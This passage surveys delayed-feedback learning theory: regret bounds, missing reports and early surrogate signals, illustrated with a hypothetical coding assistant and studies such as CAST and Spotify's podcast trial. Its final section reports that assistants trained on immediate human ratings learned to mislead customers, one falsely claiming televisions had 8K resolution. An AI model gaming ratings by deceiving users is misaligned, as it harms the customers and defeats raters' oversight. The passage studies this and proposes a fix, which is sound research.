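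Shamir and Szlak also ran experiments with 100,000 rounds, a delay of 200, and losses that stayed the same for 200 rounds at a time. The adversarial regret bound here is about 4,500 and the i.i.d. bound about 500. When the losses were shuffled within windows of more than 1,000 rounds, regret was already of the i.i.d. order, although their theory guarantees this only for windows of about 40,000 rounds or more. In another experiment, they ran standard gradient descent with windows of fewer than 200 rounds. Regret stayed near the adversarial level for windows under 100 rounds, then fell as the windows grew. They conclude that the worst case is "brittle", since modestly disturbing the order of the losses is enough to avoid it.

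A coding assistant can't shuffle its work like this, because some users would have to wait days for an urgent fix. But the result shows that delay slows learning when similar cases arrive together in runs about as long as the delay. Such runs occur naturally. Langford and colleagues note that emails and search terms can't be treated as i.i.d., because holidays, political events and the time of day make them correlated over time. Hsu and colleagues consider the extreme worst case rare, but they found in experiments that delay can quickly degrade learning when consecutive cases are correlated.

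Software work also comes in runs of similar tasks. A company might spend two months moving its customer records to a new database and the next two rebuilding its payment system. With a latency of one day, the assistant would receive nearly all the outcomes from the database project while it could still use them, but with a latency of ninety days it would receive none until the project was over. At Cursor's fastest pace of a new model every five hours, the model could also be replaced more than 400 times in ninety days, and a report about an old version might not apply to the current one.

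Some mistakes, though, recur in the same form for years. The file server code was already missing its check for double dots in 2010, and chatbots reproduced the same flaw years later. An assistant that learned about this flaw ninety days late would still have learned something useful. The additive i.i.d. result is the better guide for mistakes of this kind, while the multiplicative result is more relevant to mistakes tied to a particular project, user group or model version. To tell which bound is closer to its situation, a company would need to know how its own faults divide between the two kinds.

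### One year of the coding assistant

At 1,000 changes a day, the assistant makes 365,000 in a year. The table uses √((d + 1)T) for the worst case and d + √T for i.i.d. losses, with all constants set to 1.

| Latency | Delay | Worst-case regret | Per change | I.i.d. regret | Per change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 604 | 0.0017 | 604 | 0.0017 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | 19,100 | 0.052 | 1,600 | 0.0044 |
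| 90 days | 90,000 | 181,200 | 0.50 | 90,600 | 0.25 |

With a latency of one day, the worst-case bound is twelve times the i.i.d. bound. At ninety days it is only twice as large, because a quarter of the year passes before the first outcome arrives, whatever is assumed about the losses. The difference widens again if the deployment continues. After two years, the i.i.d. bound has risen only from 90,600 to about 90,900, because the initial wait adds to it only once, while the worst-case bound has risen to about 256,300.

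Retraining time adds to the delay. With a further week of it, the worst-case bound for ninety days' latency rises to about 188,200.

These numbers are upper limits on regret, not forecasts. If 3% of the assistant's changes are faulty, it makes 10,950 faults in a year, and its regret can't be larger than that even if the best fixed policy would have made none. The worst-case bound for a latency of one day, 19,100, is already higher, so it gives the company no new information. The i.i.d. bound for ninety days is so large because it allows for the assistant making one more fault than the best policy on each of its first 90,000 changes. In the example with ten policies that differ by one fault per hundred changes, the delay added at most 8,100 faults. The constants are also uncertain by a factor of several, so the table is better for comparing latencies than for predicting faults.

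The comparison does show that heavier use doesn't help a delayed learner in the way it helps an undelayed one. Without delay, ten times as many changes a day would cut the bound per change from 0.0017 to 0.0005. With delay, the worst-case regret per decision is about √(d/T). The delay d is the number of decisions per day times the latency in days, and T is the number of decisions per day times the length of the deployment in days. The number of decisions per day cancels, which leaves

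worst-case regret per decision ≈ √(latency / length of deployment).

With a ninety-day delay and a one-year deployment, the regret bound per decision is √(90/365), or about 0.50, whether the assistant makes 1,000 changes a day or 10,000. The total regret bound is about 1.8 million at the higher rate, ten times as large as at the lower one. With i.i.d. losses, delay adds d/T per decision to the bound, and this amount doesn't depend on the daily rate either.

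Only a shorter latency or a longer deployment lowers the worst-case figure. Lowering it to 0.01 per change requires a deployment 10,000 times as long as the latency. That is about 14 months if outcomes arrive within an hour, 27 years if they take a day, and nearly 2,500 years if they take ninety days.

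## Delays that vary, reports that cannot be traced and harm never reported

Users complain about a broken button within the hour, while corrupted records may go unnoticed for three months, so a single fixed delay only roughly describes the reports a coding assistant receives. Varying delays add about as much regret as a fixed delay equal to their average, provided that every report eventually arrives and identifies the decision it is about, but many reports of harm do neither.

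### Total delay in place of maximum delay

The regret proof for stale gradients needs only one change when delays vary. While decision t waits for its outcome, other outcomes arrive, and each moves the learner's setting by at most ηG, the step size times the steepest slope. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that the number of these arrivals, added up over all decisions, equals the total delay D. Lateness therefore adds at most ηG²D, and the regret is at most

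W²/(2η) + ηG²T/2 + ηG²D,

where W is again the width of the allowed set. With a step size of W/(G√(T + 2D)), the bound becomes W·G·√(T + 2D), which is of order √T + √D. According to György and Joulani (2020), in *Adapting to Delays and Data in Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandits*, Quanrud and Khashabi were the first to prove a bound of this order, in 2015. If every delay equals d, then D = dT and the result is the same as for a fixed delay.

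Using the total delay D instead of the maximum delay helps when most reports are quick. Each day, the assistant makes 900 page changes whose outcomes arrive within a day and 100 database changes whose outcomes take ninety days. Over a year of 365,000 changes, D is about 3.6 billion and √D is about 60,100. A bound that used the maximum delay would treat every outcome as ninety days late and give about 181,200.

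*An Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Bandits with Arbitrary Delays* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2019) proves that, with adversarial losses and bandit feedback, regret can be kept to 4√(KT) + √(8D ln K), where K is the number of options. This is the best possible order. The first term comes from seeing only the chosen option's loss, and would be there without any delay. The second comes from the delay, and would be there even if the learner saw every option's loss. The algorithm limits how fast its probabilities change with a separate penalty for each term, and adjusts only the second penalty to the delays.

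An earlier algorithm, in *Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandits with Unrestricted Delays* (Thune, Cesa-Bianchi and Seldin, 2019), required either T and D in advance or each delay at the time of the decision. Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm requires neither, because it adjusts the penalty using the backlog. A company can always count the changes that have no report yet, even though it can't tell how late the report on today's change will be.

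Their result assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that neither losses nor delays react to the learner's choices. With its constants included, the bound for ten options and the mixture of page and database changes is about 266,000, or 0.73 per change, compared with a worst possible regret of 1 per change.

### Skipping the slowest reports

A few very late outcomes can dominate the total delay. Suppose the assistant's first 400 changes of the year affect only the annual accounts, so their outcomes arrive at the end of the year, while the outcomes of all its other changes arrive immediately. The total delay D is then about 146 million, and √D is about 12,100. But the regret on those 400 changes can't exceed 400, because no loss is larger than 1. If we set them aside in the analysis, the remaining changes have no delay, and lateness adds 400 to the bound instead of 12,100.

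Thune and colleagues introduced this method, which they call skipping. In their example, it reduces the regret bound from order T^(3/4) to order T^(1/2). In general, if the learner skips a set of decisions S, the delay term becomes the number of decisions in S plus √(D′ ln K), where D′ is the total delay of the other decisions. The best choice of S minimizes this sum.

The learner doesn't know beforehand which reports will be slow. Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm therefore starts by waiting for every report and skips any that takes longer than √(D′/ln K), using a running estimate of D′. A skipped report no longer slows down learning from the others, and the algorithm still learns from it if it arrives. Ryabchenko and colleagues turned the same idea into an add-on for convex problems.

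Skipping helps only when slow reports are rare. In the mixture of page and database changes, the learner would have to skip all 36,500 database changes. The delay term would then be 36,500 plus about 18,100 for the page changes, or 54,600, which is hardly better than 60,100. Skipping also requires that no single loss be very large. If one of the 400 late reports concerns a security hole that exposed every customer's data, counting it as one ordinary fault hides most of the harm.

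### Losses that curve

Without delay, regret is of order ln T, much lower than √T, if the loss is strongly convex. A strongly convex loss curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. Squared error is one example, so the ln T rate applies to an assistant that estimates how likely each change is to be faulty and whose loss is the squared error of its estimate.

With delay, older algorithms had a bound of order d_max ln T, where d_max is the maximum delay, so one very late report could ruin the guarantee. Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, reduced the bound to order

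ln T + min{σ_max ln T, √D},

where σ_max is the maximum backlog. If only the first of 90,000 outcomes is late and it arrives after all the others, d_max ln T is about a million, whereas the new bound is about 23, leaving out constants.

Their algorithm picks the setting that best fits the gradients received so far, with a penalty for moving away from its past settings. The penalty includes past settings whose gradients are still missing, so it grows stronger with every decision. By round t, a backlog of σₜ missing gradients can shift the learner's setting by an amount of order σₜ/(t − 1) at most. The delay cost is the sum of these shifts, and one can bound it in two ways:

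- Replacing every backlog by σ_max gives σ_max × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is of order σ_max ln T.
- In the first √D rounds, each shift is at most of order 1, because the backlog can't exceed the number of earlier decisions. In later rounds, the backlogs add up to at most D and each is divided by at least √D. Both parts are therefore of order √D.

How much curvature helps depends on the backlog. Over a year with a one-day latency, σ_max ln T is about 12,800, a third less than the √D of 19,100. With a ninety-day latency, σ_max ln T is over a million, so the bound reverts to √D and curvature doesn't improve it.

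A company may not know whether its loss functions are curved. For this case, Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback*, combine several learners, each suited to a different kind of loss. The resulting regret bound is very close to the best one for whichever kind applies. An ordinary way of combining learners would add √T regret and cancel the gain from curvature. Their method adds less when the losses are curved, and it applies each late outcome to the weights that were in use when the learner made the decision.

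### One algorithm for i.i.d. and adversarial losses

The algorithm in *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, by Schlisselberg, Lancewicki, Auer and Mansour, starts by treating the losses as i.i.d. and checks for evidence that they are not. It plays all options equally often and eliminates an option once its average loss is clearly higher than the best option's.

If the losses are i.i.d., the learner never needs to try an eliminated option again. But an adversary could make that option the best one as soon as the learner stopped trying it, so the algorithm still tries eliminated options occasionally. It halves how often it tries an option after each period without surprises and doubles it when the option does much better than before. After too many surprises, or if the total regret grows larger than i.i.d. losses could explain, it switches permanently to an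 algorithm for adversarial losses, such as Zimmert and Seldin's.

With adversarial losses, regret is of order √(KT) + √D, up to logarithmic factors. With i.i.d. losses, delay adds only about σ_max times the average gap between an option and the best one to the regret.

The maximum backlog matters in the i.i.d. case because a learner needs only a certain number of outcomes to eliminate a bad option. By the time the last of these arrives, the learner has made further decisions whose outcomes are still missing. The delay adds regret through these extra decisions, and there can't be more of them than the maximum backlog. While all K options are still in play, each accounts for about σ_max/K of the missing outcomes, which is why the average gap appears in the bound. Once an option is eliminated, the delay in its remaining outcomes no longer matters. With adversarial losses, no elimination is final,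 so late reports add to the regret throughout the run.

In the earlier example, nine of the ten coding policies cause one more fault per hundred changes than the best, so the average gap across all ten is 0.009. With the mixture of page and database changes, the maximum backlog is 9,900. Multiplying the two gives about 89 extra faults from delay, leaving out constants. The adversarial delay term for the same reports is about 60,100.

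### Improvements from 2026

Much of the recent work extends the √D term to harder problems. In convex bandit problems, the learner adjusts a continuous setting but observes only the loss at that setting, not the slope. It can estimate the slope by shifting the setting slightly at random and observing the resulting loss. Ryabchenko and colleagues use these estimates in their general reduction, which takes a learner designed for undelayed feedback, with a penalty for changing its decisions, and turns it into one that handles delayed feedback. When the setting consists of k numbers, they obtain regret of order √D + T^(3/4)√k.

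The delay terms in earlier bounds were √(T·d_max) and, for a single dial, (TD)^(1/3). For the mixture of page and database changes, these are about 181,200 and 109,700, compared with 60,100 for √D. With a single dial, the part of the new bound that doesn't depend on delay is about 14,900. A company would face the single-dial problem if it adjusted how readily the assistant asks for human review and could measure only the total cost of faults and reviews.

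*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (Liu, Chen and Huang, 2026) proves a delay term of √D, up to logarithmic factors, for a continuous range of options in which similar options have similar rewards. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning with Time-Varying Movement Costs* (2026) gives guarantees for every stretch of rounds, in terms of the backlog. Such guarantees suit an assistant whose work changes during the year, because the best policy for one project may be poor for the next.

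A language model's decisions also depend on the request it receives. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. If the learner chooses among N policies, each assigning an action to every possible request, the best possible regret is of order √(KT ln N) + √(D ln N). Even with a million policies, ln N is only about 14.

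Going through a million policies one by one is slow, so a practical system would train a model to predict the loss of each action. Levy and colleagues prove that this approach can fail with a delay of just one round. In their example, the predictor makes no errors when its data are up to date, yet regret grows in proportion to T. A predictor can change so much from one round to the next that a forecast one round old is useless. They get a useful bound by assuming that the predictor changes slowly and that reports arrive in the order of the decisions. A neural network whose predictions shift abruptly after each retraining might not meet the first condition.

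### Reports that don't identify the decision

All these results assume that each report identifies the decision it concerns. In *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) remove this assumption for i.i.d. rewards. At the end of each round, their learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrived during that round. A company is in a similar position if it counts the faults reported each week but can't trace them to particular changes.

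Their algorithm uses one option for a long stretch before moving to the next, so that most of the arriving rewards belong to the current option. After comparing the options and eliminating bad ones, it runs for another stretch and discards the rewards that arrive, so that leftover rewards don't distort the next comparison. It requires the average delay as an input. The regret is of order √(KT ln K) plus K times the average delay, up to a factor of ln T in the second term. That factor disappears if no delay exceeds a known limit of at most √(T/K).

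Pike-Burke and colleagues conclude that losing the names adds essentially no regret, since the bound with named reports has the same form. This is true when the delay is much shorter than √(T/K) decisions, which for ten options and a year of the assistant's work is 191 decisions, or less than five hours. Longer delays also make the stretches spent on one policy impractically long. If reports take a day, a company can use one policy for a week, and six-sevenths of that week's reports will concern it. If reports take ninety days, getting the same proportion takes 630 days per policy, and trying ten policies takes 17 years.

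The loss from one decision may also be spread over many later rounds. For example, an inefficient database query slows a product a little every day, and the company sees only the combined slowdown from all its recent changes. Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour studied this case in *Nonstochastic Bandits with Composite Anonymous Feedback* (2018). The learner must know a limit d_max on how long a decision's effects last. Thune and colleagues report that the regret for adversarial losses is of order √(d_max·K·T·ln K), which is the best possible up to the logarithm.

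In this bound, the delay multiplies the number of options, whereas with named reports and a fixed delay it is added to that number. The learner has to keep the same option for about d_max rounds to find out which option caused the losses it sees. It then makes only about T/d_max separate choices, each with losses up to d_max times as large, so the bound scales as d_max × √(K·T/d_max) = √(d_max·K·T). For ten options and a delay of 1,000, this is about three times the best bound for named reports, ignoring constants and logarithms.

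### Reports cut off by a time limit

Some reports come too late for the learner to use. *Stochastic Bandit Models for Delayed Conversions* (Vernade, Cappé and Perchet, 2017) considers online advertising, where a purchase may come weeks after a click. In one of its models, the learner can't observe a purchase that happens more than m rounds after the ad. A company that deletes its logs after thirty days has the same problem, because it can't trace a later fault to the assistant's change.

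If no fault has been reported when the thirty days are over, the change may be sound, or its fault may not have appeared yet. To separate the two cases, the learner needs to know what share of faults appears within thirty days. Suppose a company hears of 6 faults among 10,000 changes in that time. If a fifth of all faults appear within thirty days, the best estimate of the true number is 30. If the company wrongly believes that three-fifths do, it will estimate 10.

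Vernade and colleagues assume that the learner knows the distribution of delays, and they prove lower limits on regret with and without the cut-off. Pike-Burke and colleagues note that the limit without a cut-off is of order ln T, the same as for immediate feedback. But a company can't learn the distribution of delays from logs that end after thirty days. It would need to follow at least some changes for much longer.

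### When bad news is slow

Delay is more misleading when it depends on the loss. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 changes under each of two policies, A and B. Good changes pass their checks within a day under both policies. Faulty changes under policy A corrupt records and take ninety days to show, while those under policy B crash the program at once.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Good changes | 900 | 950 |
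| Faulty changes | 100 | 50 |
| Reports after one week | 900 good | 950 good, 50 bad |
| Apparent fault rate after one week | 0% | 5% |
| True fault rate | 10% | 5% |

A learner that averages the reports it has received will choose policy A, which causes twice as many faults. Making more changes doesn't correct this, because every report about policy A is favorable for the first ninety days.

The learner can avoid the mistake by including the missing reports in its calculation. Of policy A's 1,000 changes, 100 have no report, so its fault rate could be anything from 0% to 10%. Policy B's rate is 5%, so the learner can't yet tell which is better and has to keep testing both.

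Lancewicki, Segal and colleagues, in *Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits with Unrestricted Delay Distributions* (2021), study i.i.d. rewards whose delay can depend on the reward and can be infinite. In simplified form, delay adds regret of the order of the largest average delay of any option. In the example, policy A has the largest average delay, which is 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 90,000 = 9,900 decisions at 1,000 changes a day.

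Delay can add more regret when a learner generalises from one option to another. Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, consider options described by n features, where the expected loss is a weighted sum of the features. If delay doesn't depend on the loss, it again adds the largest average delay to the regret. If delay does depend on the loss, the extra regret is √n times as large, and they prove that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 features, such as the programming language and the size of a change, the extra regret is ten times as large.

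Sometimes the delay is itself the loss, as when a company sends tasks to different AI agents and wants them finished quickly. The learner can then learn from a task before it finishes, since one that has been running for an hour already has a loss of at least an hour. Schlisselberg, Cohen and colleagues (2024) use this to get tighter bounds in *Delay as Payoff in MAB*. According to the 2026 paper's summary of their result, when a long delay is bad, delay adds only the best option's average delay to the regret bound. Once the learner has identified the best option, it doesn't have to wait for the others.

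If a long delay is good, as with the time a user spends reading a page, the extra regret is the second-largest average delay among the options. If delays depend on the payoff more generally, it is the maximum possible delay. The advantage of the smaller term disappears when options are described by features. *Contextual Linear Bandits with Delay as Payoff* (Zhang, Wang and Luo, 2025) gives a bound with the maximum delay as its delay term, and Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour prove that this is unavoidable even if the best option has no delay.

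Slow faults in code don't follow such a rule. A change that has run for eighty days without a complaint may be sound, or it may cause serious damage ten days later.

### Harm that nobody reports

Some reports never arrive. A chatbot may give poor medical advice that slows someone's recovery without that person ever suspecting the advice. Whether a learner can still learn from the remaining reports depends on which reports are missing.

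If the missing reports are a random sample, i.i.d. losses remain easy to learn from. Schlisselberg and colleagues prove a regret bound for delays that don't depend on the loss. The learner may wait for only a fraction q of the reports, but the bound's main term then grows by a factor of 1/√q. If half of all reports never arrive, that factor is about 1.4.

Missing reports weaken the bound more when losses are adversarial. If 1% of decisions never get a report, skipping them adds 0.01 × T to the bound, or 3,650 for a year of the assistant's work. This term grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average regret per decision never falls below 0.01. If no outcome arrives before the end, the total delay D is T(T − 1)/2, so √D is about 0.7T.

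In the worst case, harmful decisions look exactly like harmless ones. This case falls under partial monitoring, the part of online learning theory in which the learner receives some signal after each decision but may not see the loss. Regret can then grow in proportion to T, even with i.i.d. losses and no delay.

Suppose there are two policies, A and B, and two possible situations. In the first, every change under A causes hidden harm with a loss of 1, and changes under B cause none. In the second, changes under B cause the harm and changes under A cause none. The learner gets the same signal, "no problem reported", under both policies in both situations.

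1. Because the signals are identical, the learner behaves the same way in both situations. Let a be the average number of times it chooses A in T decisions.
2. In the first situation, its expected regret is a.
3. In the second, it is T − a.
4. The two add up to T, so in at least one situation the expected regret is T/2 or more.

The argument applies to every algorithm, including one that chooses at random. If the harmful policy causes only one extra fault per hundred changes, the minimum is 0.01 × T/2, or 1,825 unreported faults in a year. More data can't help, because every additional signal is the same. In the earlier example, if policy A's faults were never reported while policy B's were, a learner that treated the absence of a report as the absence of a fault would choose policy A forever.

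Regret need not grow in proportion to T if the company can audit changes. Suppose each audit adds as much regret as one fault and reveals how both policies would have done on that change. After n audits, the company can choose a policy whose regret per change is of order 1/√n. The total regret is then of order n + T/√n. Choosing n = T^(2/3) makes the two terms equal, so the total regret is of order T^(2/3), which is still higher than √T.

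For a year of the assistant's work, this means about 5,100 audits, or 1.4% of all changes. The audits work only if they detect the harm, and an auditor who examines a change on the day it goes live may miss a fault that takes ninety days to appear.

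## Early signals used in place of late outcomes

A company that has to wait ninety days to learn whether a code change was faulty usually has earlier signals, such as whether the change passed its tests, whether a reviewer approved it, and whether the team reverted it within days. Statisticians call an early signal used in place of a late outcome a surrogate. Learning from a surrogate can cut the delay from months to minutes. But the learner then improves the signal, and the outcome improves only if the two are connected in the right way.

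### When a signal can replace an outcome

The biostatistician Ross Prentice stated the standard condition for clinical trials in 1989. For anyone who already knows the signal, knowing which action produced it must add nothing to the prediction of the outcome. With action A, signal S and outcome Y, this means

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S).

The action then affects the outcome only through the signal. The signal must also be informative, meaning that bad outcomes are more likely after some signals than after others.

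The economist Susan Athey and her co-authors extended the idea to several signals. Their surrogate index is a prediction of the late outcome from early signals, based on older data that records both. Several signals together may capture effects of an action that any single one would miss. The index also requires the signals to relate to the outcome now as they did in the older data.

If the surrogate is whether the coding assistant's change passes its tests, Prentice's condition holds when passing changes are equally likely to be faulty whichever policy wrote them. It fails if one policy writes code that works only for the tested cases.

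The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate that failed. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave many of them drugs that suppress these beats. The trial enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent from killing patients, caused 43 of the deaths on the drugs and 16 of those on placebo.

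Extra heartbeats predicted death among untreated patients. But the drugs that suppressed them could also trigger fatal rhythm disturbances, which the count of extra beats didn't capture. A doctor who learned only from that count would have kept prescribing the drugs, causing about five extra deaths per hundred patients.

### Good for single cases, wrong for policies

A surrogate can predict outcomes well for individual decisions and still rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose the coding assistant makes 1,000 changes under each of two policies, and the surrogate is whether a reviewer approves a change on first reading.

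| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved at first reading | 980 | 900 |
| Of these, later found faulty | 98 (10%) | 27 (3%) |
| Sent back for revision | 20 | 100 |
| Of these, later found faulty | 10 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
| All faulty changes | 108 | 57 |

Across both policies, 6.6% of the changes approved immediately are faulty, compared with 33% of those sent back, so approval is a good sign for any single change. But policy A gets more approvals than the other policy and causes nearly twice as many faults, perhaps because its code is easy to read but hard to get right.

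*When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme version of this reversal in a simulation with five options. The signal correlated at +0.77 with the outcome across individual cases, but it ranked the options in exactly the reverse order of their outcomes. Choosing the option with the best signal gave results 50% worse than choosing at random.

They also found the reversal in public data on forest types, where the signal was a classifier's confidence. They gave rare types extra weight in training, a common way to deal with unbalanced data. With moderate weighting, the correlation across individual cases was still +0.32, but following the signal was 27% worse than always choosing the best single option. With the strongest weighting, it was 83% worse.

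Lee and colleagues, who work at the online services marketplace Thumbtack, saw signs of the same problem in a system that chooses among five push notifications. Users who responded on the same day were more likely to become customers later. Yet the messages with higher same-day response tended to have lower later conversion (a correlation of about −0.8), though five messages are too few to establish this firmly. The researchers recommend comparing the options' ranking on the signal with their ranking on the outcome, and dropping the signal if the two clearly disagree. For slow faults, a company can make this comparison only after ninety days, unless it has older data.

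### What a good signal saves

*Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) studies a forecaster that predicts late outcomes for N items, such as whether customers will finish a newly released ebook within 90 days. Each outcome arrives d predictions late. A forecaster that learns about each item separately may have to make d predictions about each one before that item's first outcome arrives, so its worst-case regret is of order d × N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

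Their "factored forecaster" splits the prediction in two:

P(outcome | item) = Σ P(outcome | signal) × P(signal | item), with the sum running over the possible signals.

The signal might be how far a customer has read after one day. The forecaster can update P(signal | item) almost at once. It has to wait for late outcomes to update P(outcome | signal), but this distribution is the same for every item, so the forecaster needs to learn it only once. For a small, fixed number of signals, the regret falls to order d + N. The proof assumes Prentice's condition, with the item in place of the action.

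Suppose the coding assistant works on 100 codebases and forecasts whether each change will prove faulty, with three possible signals and a delay of 1,000 changes. Over a year, leaving out constants, the bound is about 1.6 million for separate forecasts and about 73,000 for the factored forecaster. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so always forecasting 50% gives a loss of 0.69 per change. That adds up to about 253,000 over the year, and only the factored bound is lower.

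Mann and colleagues tested the method on about 8,300 GitHub projects. They predicted whether a project would receive at least three code updates in the next three weeks, using the number of updates in the first week as the signal. When they switched from quiet projects to busy ones partway through, the factored forecaster recovered about two and a half weeks sooner than one that ignored the signal.

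In a second experiment, on purchases in an online marketplace, the factored forecaster did better than a direct forecaster when new items kept appearing but worse when the mix of items changed slowly. The early signal didn't fully determine the outcome, so the factored forecaster kept making an error that the direct one could avoid. Adding a correction for each item, learned from the late outcomes, removed most of this disadvantage.

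Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, work out when early signals help with bandit feedback. The learner chooses one of K options, immediately sees one of S possible signals, and learns the loss d rounds later. The loss depends on the option only through the signal. Apart from logarithmic factors, the best possible regret depends on whether the meaning of the signals is stable:

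| Losses that follow each signal | Order of regret |
|---|---|
| I.i.d. | √((K + min{S, d})T) |
| Adversarial | √((K + d)T) |

In the i.i.d. case, their algorithm waits for real losses until it has seen d of them for a given signal. After that, it uses the average loss for that signal as soon as the signal appears. In the adversarial case, the regret is the same as without signals, because past losses don't show what a signal means today. For the coding assistant, "all tests passed" could change meaning whenever a new model version writes different tests.

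The i.i.d. formula leaves out the regret from learning what the signals mean. Esposito and colleagues prove that this learning can add regret of order (d + 1)√S, up to the worst-case regret without signals. For ten policies, three signals and a year of the assistant's work, the formula gives a regret of about 2,200. With a latency of one day, learning adds about 1,700, and the total is still far below the 19,200 without signals. With a latency of ninety days, learning adds about 156,000, not much less than the 181,000 without signals. A new surrogate for slow faults may therefore reduce regret only a little in its first year, unless the company has older data that link the signal to the faults.

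### Signals that become more reliable with time

The audio streaming service Spotify had such data. It wants to recommend podcasts that listeners keep returning to, so it counts the days on which a listener plays a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Waiting for the full count would leave every new show without data for two months.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) uses each day of listening as soon as it happens. Its model learns from older shows how listening on one day relates to listening on later days. For a new show, the model uses the days seen so far to estimate the 60-day count and how uncertain that estimate is. The algorithm then draws a plausible value for each show and recommends the show with the highest draw, so it still tries shows whose estimates are uncertain.

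The paper's regret bound is the bound for delayed rewards multiplied by e^(−V), where V measures how much can be learned about a show's true average from the early data. Suppose there is only one early signal, and its average for each show has a correlation of ρ with the show's average outcome. With many listeners and no final outcomes yet, e^(−V) is √(1 − ρ²). This is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 but 0.87 for 0.5, so a moderately good signal lowers the bound only slightly.

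Zhang and colleagues used 8.77 million listening records to simulate choosing among 200 shows. An algorithm that looked only at whether listeners came back on the second day kept adding regret at a steady rate. One that waited for the full 60-day count did about as badly at first but improved after day 60. The impatient algorithm did only slightly worse than one that saw all 60 days immediately. Without the knowledge from older shows, it did no better than the algorithm that waited.

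Spotify then ran a two-month trial with hundreds of millions of users. The existing system learned only from complete 60-day records and gave newer shows a default score. For recently released shows, the new method raised 60-day listening per recommendation by over 50%. Across all shows in that part of the app, the gains ranged from 7% to just over 10%, while the number of shows users tried for the first time fell slightly.

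The company can observe listening habits as they form. A fault that causes no symptoms for eighty days gives it nothing to observe during that time, so V would be close to zero for most of the wait.

### Paying for some of the true outcomes

A company can also check a surrogate by paying to learn the true outcome of some decisions, for example through an expensive audit. Lee and Kosorok (2026), in *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward*, present an algorithm that receives the surrogate after each decision and then chooses whether to buy the true outcome, up to B times in T decisions.

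The algorithm predicts the loss from the surrogate and corrects the prediction whenever it buys the outcome:

estimated loss = predicted loss + (true loss − predicted loss) / (probability of an audit).

Suppose the prediction for a group of changes is a 5% fault rate, the true rate is 10%, and the company audits one change in twenty. An unaudited change counts as the prediction, 0.05. An audited change counts as 19.05 if it has a fault and −0.95 if it doesn't. The average over all changes is 0.10, the true rate. A bad prediction from the surrogate makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them.

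When the algorithm compares N policies, its regret is of order √(KT ln N) × (1 + √(T/B)), apart from further logarithmic factors. The factor 1 + √(T/B) is 2 if the company audits every change, about 4 if it audits 10% and 11 if it audits 1%. Lee and Kosorok prove that no algorithm can avoid the √(T/B) dependence in general.

Their algorithm audits more often when the competing policies would have acted differently and when the surrogate leaves the outcome most uncertain. Seeing the surrogate before deciding whether to audit can greatly reduce regret. In their example, the surrogate shows whether the true outcome will reveal which of two actions is better, but not which one it is. For the coding assistant, the surrogate might be a log of whether anyone has used the new code yet, since an unused feature can't have failed. A learner that looks at the surrogate first can keep its expected regret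 below 1, however long it runs. One that has to choose its audits beforehand can have a regret of at least T/(8B), which is about 456 for T = 365,000 decisions and B = 100 audits.

These results assume that paying reveals the outcome at once, so they don't cover faults that only time will reveal.

### Ratings, hindsight and foresight in AI training

Developers also train AI systems on surrogates. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. The raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Other early signals include passed tests, accepted code suggestions and the verdict of a judge who watches two models debate.

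*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how immediate ratings affect advice. It trained small Llama models as shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. A larger model played the customers and raters. The true utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked a feature the customer needed. Otherwise it was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings went on, the ratings rose while true utility fell below zero. One assistant learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

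Their alternative is reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). After each conversation, a model simulates what the customer does next and how it turns out, and the rater sees this before giving a rating. The simulation may contain errors, but the assistant's sales talk doesn't influence them, so the assistant gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues then ran a study with 200 people, assigning each at random to one of the two kinds of assistant:

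| | Immediate ratings (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regretted purchases | 0.64 | 0.23 |

"Regretted" has its everyday meaning here, and the researchers measured it by whether buyers chose to return the product. The two assistants received almost the same immediate ratings, although customers of the first would on average have been better off buying nothing.

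RLHS replaces the real outcome with a simulated one, so it can only correct mistakes whose consequences the simulator can produce. Whether a television has 8K resolution is easy to look up, but if the simulator doesn't model a database command that corrupts records after three months, it will show the rater a change that works. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex chains of consequences will need more adaptive simulations.

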